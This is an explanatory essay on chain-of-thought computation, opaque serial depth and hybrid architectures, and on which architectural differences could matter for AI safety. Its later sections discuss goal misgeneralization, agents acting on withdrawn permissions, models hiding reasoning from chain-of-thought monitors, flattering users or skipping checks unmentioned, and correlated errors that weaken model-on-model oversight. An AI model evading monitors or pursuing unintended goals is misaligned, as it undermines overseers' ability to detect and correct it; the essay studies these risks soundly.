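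*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates how much computation a model can do between two written tokens. It counts the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, when everything that can run in parallel does. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the chain has at most 11,322 + 20·log₂T operations for an input of T tokens. This limit is 11,522 for a thousand tokens and 11,662 for 131,000, an increase of only about 1 percent. But if the model writes a thousand tokens, it can run up to a thousand such chains in a row, or more than 11 million operations.

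### How many steps a problem needs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes about T tokens. T may grow as any fixed power of the input length n, and the network's width only has to grow with log n.

In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate per step. For example, to compute "x₂ and not x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model first writes 1, the value of "not x₁". It then combines this with x₂ and writes 1, the circuit's output. At each step, the position code specifies the next gate and which two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, and the feedforward network computes the result.

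A transformer can therefore play the shell game by writing a number of tokens proportional to the number of swaps. This result is about expressive power. It allows a different network for each input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the position codes, and it does not show that training would find such a network.

A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. If a model writes t binary symbols, there are only 2ᵗ possible texts, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. For an input of 1,024 symbols and a chain of log₂ 1,024 = 10 symbols, a constant-depth circuit can check all 1,024 possible texts. Li, Liu and colleagues used this argument to show that a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the input length, keeps a transformer within the same limits as a single pass.

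Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what longer chains can and cannot do:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | Every tracking problem with finitely many states, but nothing that needs much more than n² time or more than about n units of memory |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a path leads from one point to another in a graph with one-way links |
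| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

The positive results assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified layer normalization. The limits hold without these assumptions, so training cannot make a transformer solve every polynomial-time problem with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to n.

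Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on the shell game. The models solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, the same as guessing one of five positions. As a control, the researchers gave other models the same running arrangements as training labels but did not let them read their earlier answers back. These models did much worse, so the benefit came from reusing the written results and not just from having more labels. In an earlier experiment that they cite, asking a model to write a row of dots before answering did not help, since dots give the model more passes but carry no intermediate results.

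### A transformer and a hybrid that both write

If text can replace a recurrent state, built-in recurrence should matter less in models that reason in writing. Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, tested this with the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 transformer and Olmo Hybrid. They compared versions trained to follow instructions with versions trained to reason before answering, on five kinds of synthetic problem:

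- Pointer swaps are the state-based recall task from the Olmo Hybrid experiments, in which variables that point into a list of bits swap values.
- The planet task is similar, but the variables hold orbital periods from a table and the answer is a planet's name.
- In the bracket task, the model fills in a missing closing bracket in a nested sequence.
- In the collision task, particles of equal mass exchange velocities when they meet, and the model gives one particle's final velocity.
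- In layered arithmetic, each new variable is a sum or difference of earlier ones, and the model gives the value of one of them.

| Task | Without reasoning training | Transformer with reasoning | Hybrid with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer swaps | 43–53% (transformer), 32–43% (hybrid) | Near 100% with 4 swaps, near chance with 64 | About the same |
| Planets | Near chance | 95–97% with 4 swaps, often no answer with 32 | About the same, but stops answering sooner |
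| Brackets | About 33% | At best 67%, and 22% on sequences of 2,048 | At best 79%, and never below 38% |
| 32 collisions | 27–40% across all sizes | 49% | 94% |
| Arithmetic, 32 layers | About 25% | 56% | 30% |

Written-out reasoning affected accuracy far more than architecture did. Without it, both the transformer and the hybrid were near chance at the planet task even with four swaps, which 32 layers should easily be enough to track. The depth limit therefore can't explain the failure, and the hybrid's recurrent layers didn't prevent it. The transformer's apparent lead on pointer swaps means little, because the example prompt offers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as possible values of a bit, and a model that ignored the impossible options would get about 50 percent by guessing.

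The comparison does not separate the effects of reasoning training and a longer output limit. The reasoning models could write up to 4,000 tokens, while the instruction-following models were limited to 256 and told to return only the answer. This fits the theory that the written steps carry out the computation, but it does not show how the instruction-following models would do if asked to write out each step.

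The hybrid led by 45 points on problems with 32 collisions but trailed by 26 on layered arithmetic. Each setting had a thousand problems, so chance cannot explain gaps this large. Rawat and colleagues conclude that recurrence helps with long chains of updates, while attention helps with looking up many separate values. In the arithmetic task, each variable keeps the value it is first given, whereas in the collision task the model has to find each particle's latest velocity among many old ones. Finding the latest of many similar entries is a known weakness of transformers.

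But exchanging velocities is the same operation as swapping pointers, and the two designs did equally well on pointer swaps. The extra lookup in that task may hide the hybrid's advantage, or the advantage may depend on details of the format.

The token limit also affected the results. Writing out all 64 velocities after each of 64 collisions would take at least 4,096 tokens, more than the models had. Writing only the two that change would take a few hundred, so success depends partly on how compactly a model keeps its record. At this size, the transformer often ran out of tokens before answering, while the hybrid still scored 75 percent. Most failed attempts seemed to be stuck in repetitive loops, so a higher limit might not have helped. The limit does not explain why the hybrid was less accurate than the transformer in the arithmetic task, because the hybrid finished its answers more often.

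The study tested only one pair of models, and their training may not have fully matched. Rawat and colleagues list the same training stages for both, but only the hybrid's reasoning version is labelled "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, the first of three stages after pretraining.

### When a hybrid can write less

Even if two designs reach the same answer, one may need less written-out reasoning. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, by Tomasz Steifer, proves this for a task that combines parity with recall. The model reads n bits and then a position j. It must output the bit at position j if the string has an even number of 1s, and the opposite bit otherwise. For 1 0 1 1 and j = 2, the bit is 0 and the number of 1s is odd, so the answer is 1.

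| Design | Writing needed before the answer |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers | None |
| Attention only | At least some fixed power of n |
| Gated DeltaNet only | No amount is enough, unless the state holds at least n − 1 bits |

In the hybrid, the recurrent layer tracks parity as it reads. One attention layer then finds j, and the other fetches the bit at that position. The recurrent model fails for the same reason as in the earlier recall proofs.

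The bound for attention follows from the number of gates needed to compute parity. With fixed-precision numbers, a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can imitate each pass and check all possible texts of S tokens at once. Such a circuit needs at least 2 to the power of about n^(1/(d−1)) gates to compute parity, where d is its depth. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with S, so for the circuit to be that large, S must grow at least as fast as n^(1/(d−1)).

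This bound is small in practice. Ignoring constants, it is the tenth root of n when d = 11, or only about 4 for a million bits. Writing out the running parity would take a million tokens, and the proof doesn't establish where the true minimum lies between these figures.

Unlike the earlier proof for Olmo Hybrid, this one doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, but it does assume fixed precision. If precision could grow with the input, a transformer might count the 1s in a single pass, and the hybrid's advantage on this task could disappear. Steifer also set the hybrid's weights by hand. The input repeats every bit so that a layer without negative eigenvalues can track parity, and the design relies on rounding. For example, multiplying a stored number by ¾ leaves it unchanged because the result rounds back up. Steifer did not test whether a hybrid would learn a similar solution through training.

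### Tasks that take people a day or more

If fixed depth were a serious obstacle to long work, progress on long tasks should have stalled or required much deeper networks. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

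Depth has grown much less. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that in open-weight models, the longest chain of computation between written tokens closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greater depth in a single pass is therefore unlikely to explain most of the progress on long tasks.

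ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get little harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so growth in that range overstates progress. The growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

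The hours a task takes a human don't measure how many dependent updates it requires, because much of a long software task consists of reading, trying things and checking them. An agent can also keep notes in files or write a program that tracks a million swaps exactly. METR's results therefore show that the limits of a single pass don't prevent long work when a model can store its state outside the network. They don't show which architecture does this best, and some of the models tested may contain recurrent layers.

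### Cost, mistakes and unwritten steps

Every written token requires another pass through the model, and in a transformer with full attention it also adds to the memory that later tokens must search. For a problem that needs n² steps, an input of 1,000 tokens could require a million tokens of reasoning. Developers are combining written reasoning with recurrence by using hybrids, which need less computation per token. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Nemotron Nano 2 and Falcon-H1R among recent reasoning models that use them. In the same paper, changing how fast a hybrid's recurrent memory fades changed the length of its reasoning, and one setting shortened the reasoning with no detected loss of accuracy.

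Text has an advantage over a linear recurrent state because choosing a token discards small errors in the internal vectors. But a wrong token stays in the text, and later steps build on it unless the model corrects it. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time and nothing is corrected, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right only 37 percent of the time. If each step is right 99.99 percent of the time, the whole chain is right 90 percent of the time.

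Written reasoning can cause trouble because the text grows with every update. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) compared it with a recurrent state that a language model updates without lengthening its context. The recurrent version generalized better to longer sequences on parity and on tracking the values of variables. With written reasoning, the model has to find its place in the growing text, which the small transformers trained with chain of thought also had trouble doing.

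Written-out reasoning also cannot help with steps a model takes before it writes anything. The number of layers limits both how the model reads the prompt and how it chooses each new token. Fixed depth therefore still matters when a model must answer immediately, or when it misreads the prompt before it starts to reason.

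## Which differences could matter for safety

Many differences between architectures are weaknesses that a developer can find by testing. For example, a test with a phone book will show whether a recurrent model can look up a number. Safety depends more on cases where a model passes its tests and later behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

### Four tests for a difference

An architectural difference could contribute to such cases if it passes four tests:

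- It appears on inputs that training and evaluation did not cover. Otherwise, developers can measure it and correct it before release.
- It decides between intended and unintended behaviour. A small gap in spelling accuracy does not, but a gap in how reliably agents respect a withdrawn permission does.
- It survives scale and ordinary training.
- It separates architectures in use. A flaw specific to multilayer perceptrons matters little if nobody builds assistants from them.

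The table applies these tests to four candidates. "Measured" means an experiment compared architectures directly, "calculated" means the answer follows from the design, and "inferred" means the answer rests on an argument from related results.

| Difference | New inputs | Intended or unintended behaviour | Scale and training | Architectures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cue a model follows | Measured in image classifiers | Inferred | Training changes it greatly; effect of scale unknown | Measured in one pair of image encoders |
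| Tracking and recall over long inputs | Measured | Inferred | Measured up to 7 billion weights; written reasoning reduces it | Measured for transformers and hybrids |
| Reasoning that leaves no text | Calculated | Indirect, through what people can check | Calculated | Moderate for current hybrids, large for latent reasoning |
| Which mistakes a model makes | Not tested | Inferred | Unknown | Measured for one family with a Mamba model |

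### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and moving right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not determine which goal an agent learned.

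Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. To distinguish it from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, which gives the path a probability of

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R),

where η(R) is how plausible each reward is beforehand. The alternative is that the path comes from a mechanism with no goal, and a similar sum gives its probability. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and its path fits the goal-directed explanation better. A character that gets stuck against a wall is merely incompetent, but one that runs efficiently past the coin to the end of the level has misgeneralized.

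Architecture could influence which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy for the intended goal when the proxy brings reward more often or depends on features that the model's inductive biases favour. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour instead of shape.

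This preference may have little to do with the architecture. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces the result and shows that changing only the random seed can switch the preference to shape. The paper traces the behaviour to which of the image's red, green and blue channels an agent uses to find its target. The yellow gem is bright in both the red and green channels, while the red line is bright only in the red channel, so an agent that relied on the green channel could find the gem and miss the line.

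Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced which objects agents chose more than colour did. They trained 108 convolutional agents to reach objects such as a red cross, 96 of them on two goals in succession, and then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Object scores based on some of its choices predicted which object it would choose more often for 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

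The agents' training history strongly affected what they valued. They still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

Goal misgeneralization thus produces unintended behaviour on new inputs, but these experiments do not show that it depends on architecture. No known published experiment trains agents with different architectures on the same levels and compares the goals they learn. The 32-point gap in shape bias between the two CLIP encoders suggests that agents built on them might learn different proxies, but this is an inference from classification results.

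Such an experiment would need many runs, because the seed alone can change the result. If one design came to prefer colour in 60 percent of runs and another in 40 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level would require about 95 runs of each. Brown and Young trained 298 agents, so that many runs is feasible for small networks.

A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps show where inductive bias could affect which goal an agent learns. Suppose that the intended goal and the proxy differ in a share α of the training levels, and that rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent that follows the proxy wherever they differ then loses at most α in average reward. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best average reward, it can accept this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if α is 1 percent and ε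 is 2 percent, average reward doesn't determine which of the two goals the agent learns, so the learner's inductive bias has to.

Training an agent to minimize its worst-case regret can close the gap. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best reward on any mix of levels it later encounters. This holds for every architecture, provided that training finds such an agent. More varied data can also help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

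### Permissions and instructions in long interactions

An agent that works for hours may receive changing instructions. A user might allow it to delete files, withdraw the permission later and then restore it for one folder. In the simplest case, the agent has to find the latest message that grants or withdraws the permission and ignore everything else. This has the same structure as finding the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's. Small transformers failed at that task on strings longer than those in training, while LSTMs succeeded.

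A model must instead recall an instruction that never changes, such as a rule at the start of a conversation against sharing a password. A recurrent model is at a disadvantage here because its fixed-size state may lose the rule as the conversation grows. Transformers should therefore be more prone to acting on outdated permissions, and recurrent models more prone to forgetting old rules. A hybrid could in principle avoid both problems. These predictions come from synthetic tasks, and a model trained on many long conversations may behave differently.

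Refusal behavior learned in training is stored in a model's weights, so the model does not have to recall it from the conversation. But whether a request is harmful can depend on earlier parts of the conversation, such as who is asking and why, and a model that fails to retain those details could wrongly refuse or comply.

Mozer and colleagues argue that poor state tracking already causes failures in conversation. In another round of their number-guessing game, Gemini 3 Fast answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, although no number is both below 41 and above 70. They also blame poor state tracking for the loss of coherence over many turns that Laban and colleagues reported in 2025, and for the breakdowns in cooperation between agents that Khatua and colleagues reported in 2026.

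The cause of these failures is uncertain. Gemini's earlier answers were still in the conversation, so the model could have stayed consistent by looking them up. Long conversations also contain more distracting text and may be less like the training data. To find out whether architecture is responsible, researchers would have to run matched models through the same conversations and count how often each acts on a withdrawn permission or breaks a standing rule. The closest comparison is between the scores of Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 on long inputs, but those scores measure whether a model can find information, not whether it follows instructions.

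Developers also have remedies that work for any architecture. An agent can keep a written list of its current permissions, and ordinary software can block an action the user has not allowed. Differences in state tracking therefore matter most when a developer relies on the model's own memory to enforce a rule.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A transformer has to write out long reasoning, so people or other models can read its intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues based a safety argument on this in a 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues relay it, the argument is that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

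Opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of the longest computation between written tokens, puts a number on this. Sheffield and colleagues refined the definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer,

depth ≈ L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the internal vectors, S the length of the input, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an input of 32,768 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 15 + 17 = 80 steps and the whole model 2,560.

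Other designs could do far more reasoning without writing it out. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its final internal vectors back into its first layer instead of choosing a word, so each step of reasoning adds the depth of a full pass. The table compares models of the size in the example. The figure for the nonlinear recurrent model uses the growth rate (L + S)·log₂ d, derived by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and omits constant factors.

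| Design | Steps that leave no text |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,560 |
| Transformer that runs all its layers four times | 10,240 |
| Nonlinear recurrent model | About 394,000 |
| Transformer with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 2,560,000 |

Linear recurrent models such as Mamba also carry an unreadable state from token to token, but they can do less serial reasoning in it than the nonlinear model can. Their updates can be combined in pairs, so 32,768 updates take only 15 sequential rounds. The same property lets them train in parallel. DeltaNet's rounds are longer because its updates involve matrix products. Sheffield and colleagues describe the increase in depth as moderate for both designs.

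The increase is still noticeable in models that people use. Kimi-K3, which contains Gated DeltaNet layers, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they attribute that to a flaw in their definition, because the extra steps are long chains of operations that take very little compute. Depth also varies among transformers. Using an automatic calculator, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got a depth of 4,096 for a design that activates 11 billion of its 91 billion weights for each token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

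OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to attribute a loss of readability to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues say its written reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier OpenAI models. Some reporting suggests that Astra loops its layers. If the models just before it were shallower than GPT-4, Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, even at less than twice GPT-4's depth. Greater depth could therefore have contributed to the loss of readability, but the cause remains unclear.

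A common objection is that written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The argument from depth only partly answers this objection. When a task is too long for a single pass, the text has to carry intermediate results, so at least some of it contributes to the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, in which models struggled to hide the relevant behaviour from a monitor on tasks they could do well only with written reasoning.

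Many decisions that matter for safety may need far fewer steps. A model could perhaps decide within one pass to flatter a user or skip a tedious check, without mentioning the decision in its text. Low opaque depth would not remove this problem, and greater depth would extend it from simple choices to longer plans.

Training can also make a model's text harder to read without any change to the architecture. Pretraining on human writing gives words their usual meanings, but later training for correct answers rewards any text that helps produce them, whether or not people can read it. Sheffield and colleagues leave this effect out of their measure so that developers can calculate depth before training begins. A model therefore keeps the same score even if its reasoning becomes garbled. Some text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage at once instead of writing word by word, also count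 as shallow, although Sheffield and colleagues suspect their reasoning will be much harder to follow.

Opaque depth affects whether people can notice unintended behaviour, though it does not itself determine whether behaviour is intended or unintended. It has firmer support than the other candidates in one respect, because the limit on depth holds for every setting of the weights, while training data can change which cue a network prefers. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures. The calculations for Mamba and DeltaNet support the narrower recommendation to avoid designs in which unreadable steps accumulate one by one.

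### Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

Developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, which helps only if the checker does not make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1 percent of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

0.1² + ρ·0.1·0.9,

or 4.6 percent for ρ = 0.4 and 8.2 percent for ρ = 0.8. At the higher correlation, the second checker adds little. If models of different architectures made different mistakes, pairing them would be a cheap safeguard.

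Superficially different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes but does not separate their effects. Some of the answers may also have leaked into the training data.

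In a larger set of 349 models, Kim and colleagues jointly estimated the effects of several factors. Sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their architectures differed. But the architecture labels came from a public leaderboard, and they probably distinguish between transformer families more often than between transformers and recurrent models.

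Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did include a recurrent model. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly, they would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52 percent of them. If they actually agree on 76 percent, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their top choices.

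Goel and colleagues found that κ rises with capability across 130 models, and that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks may therefore also score that model's answers too high.

To test the effect of architecture, the researchers compared a Mamba model from the Falcon family with a Falcon transformer and with transformers from two other developers. All the models were similar in size, and the other developers' models had accuracy within 5 percent of the Mamba model's.

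| Pair | κ before instruction tuning | κ after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, because the two Falcon models resemble each other despite their different designs. Their figures can also be read as evidence that architecture has an effect. In all four comparisons with an outside model, Falcon Mamba was less than half as similar to that model as the Falcon transformer was. Instruction tuning had a larger effect, raising similarity to the outside models by a factor of about four to seven, but it did not close the gap between the two Falcon models.

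The evidence is thin because it comes from one Mamba model, and models from the same developer may have been trained on different data. The scores are also for ordinary exam questions, so they do not measure whether a recurrent checker would notice a harmful action that a transformer overlooks.

### The case that data and objectives matter more

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that architecture has only a minor influence on how models behave. Changing the training data altered which cues image classifiers followed and which goals CoinRun agents pursued, and changing the order of training stages altered what Brown and Young's agents preferred. On this view, a developer who wants a model to generalize safely should work on data and objectives and choose the architecture based on cost.

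This is the better-supported view for cue preference and learned goals. But most of these experiments held the architecture fixed, so they could not have detected its effect. Data and architecture can both have large effects, as the two CLIP encoders show. The view is weakest for opaque depth, because training cannot raise that limit.

### Direct comparisons of safety behaviour

The most direct test would be to fine-tune a transformer and a recurrent or hybrid model on the same data and compare how harmful behaviour spreads. An obvious case to study is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. There seems to be no published comparison of emergent misalignment across these architectures, so any claim that hybrids are safer or more dangerous in this respect is speculation.

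The experiment would be practical because Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are close in size and training, but it would need careful controls. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes how small features of the data can produce a misleading result. A few well-behaved examples at first appeared to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on response length. With lengths equalized and content unchanged, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

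A comparison of architectures could go wrong in the same way if one design were more sensitive to response length than the other. Using the same fine-tuning recipe for both models is another risk. Olmo Hybrid lost ground in mathematics under a recipe developed for Olmo 3, so a shared recipe might also damage one model's safety training more than the other's. Researchers would need to tune the recipe separately for each model, make sure both learn the narrow task equally well, and repeat the runs with several seeds before attributing any remaining difference to architecture.
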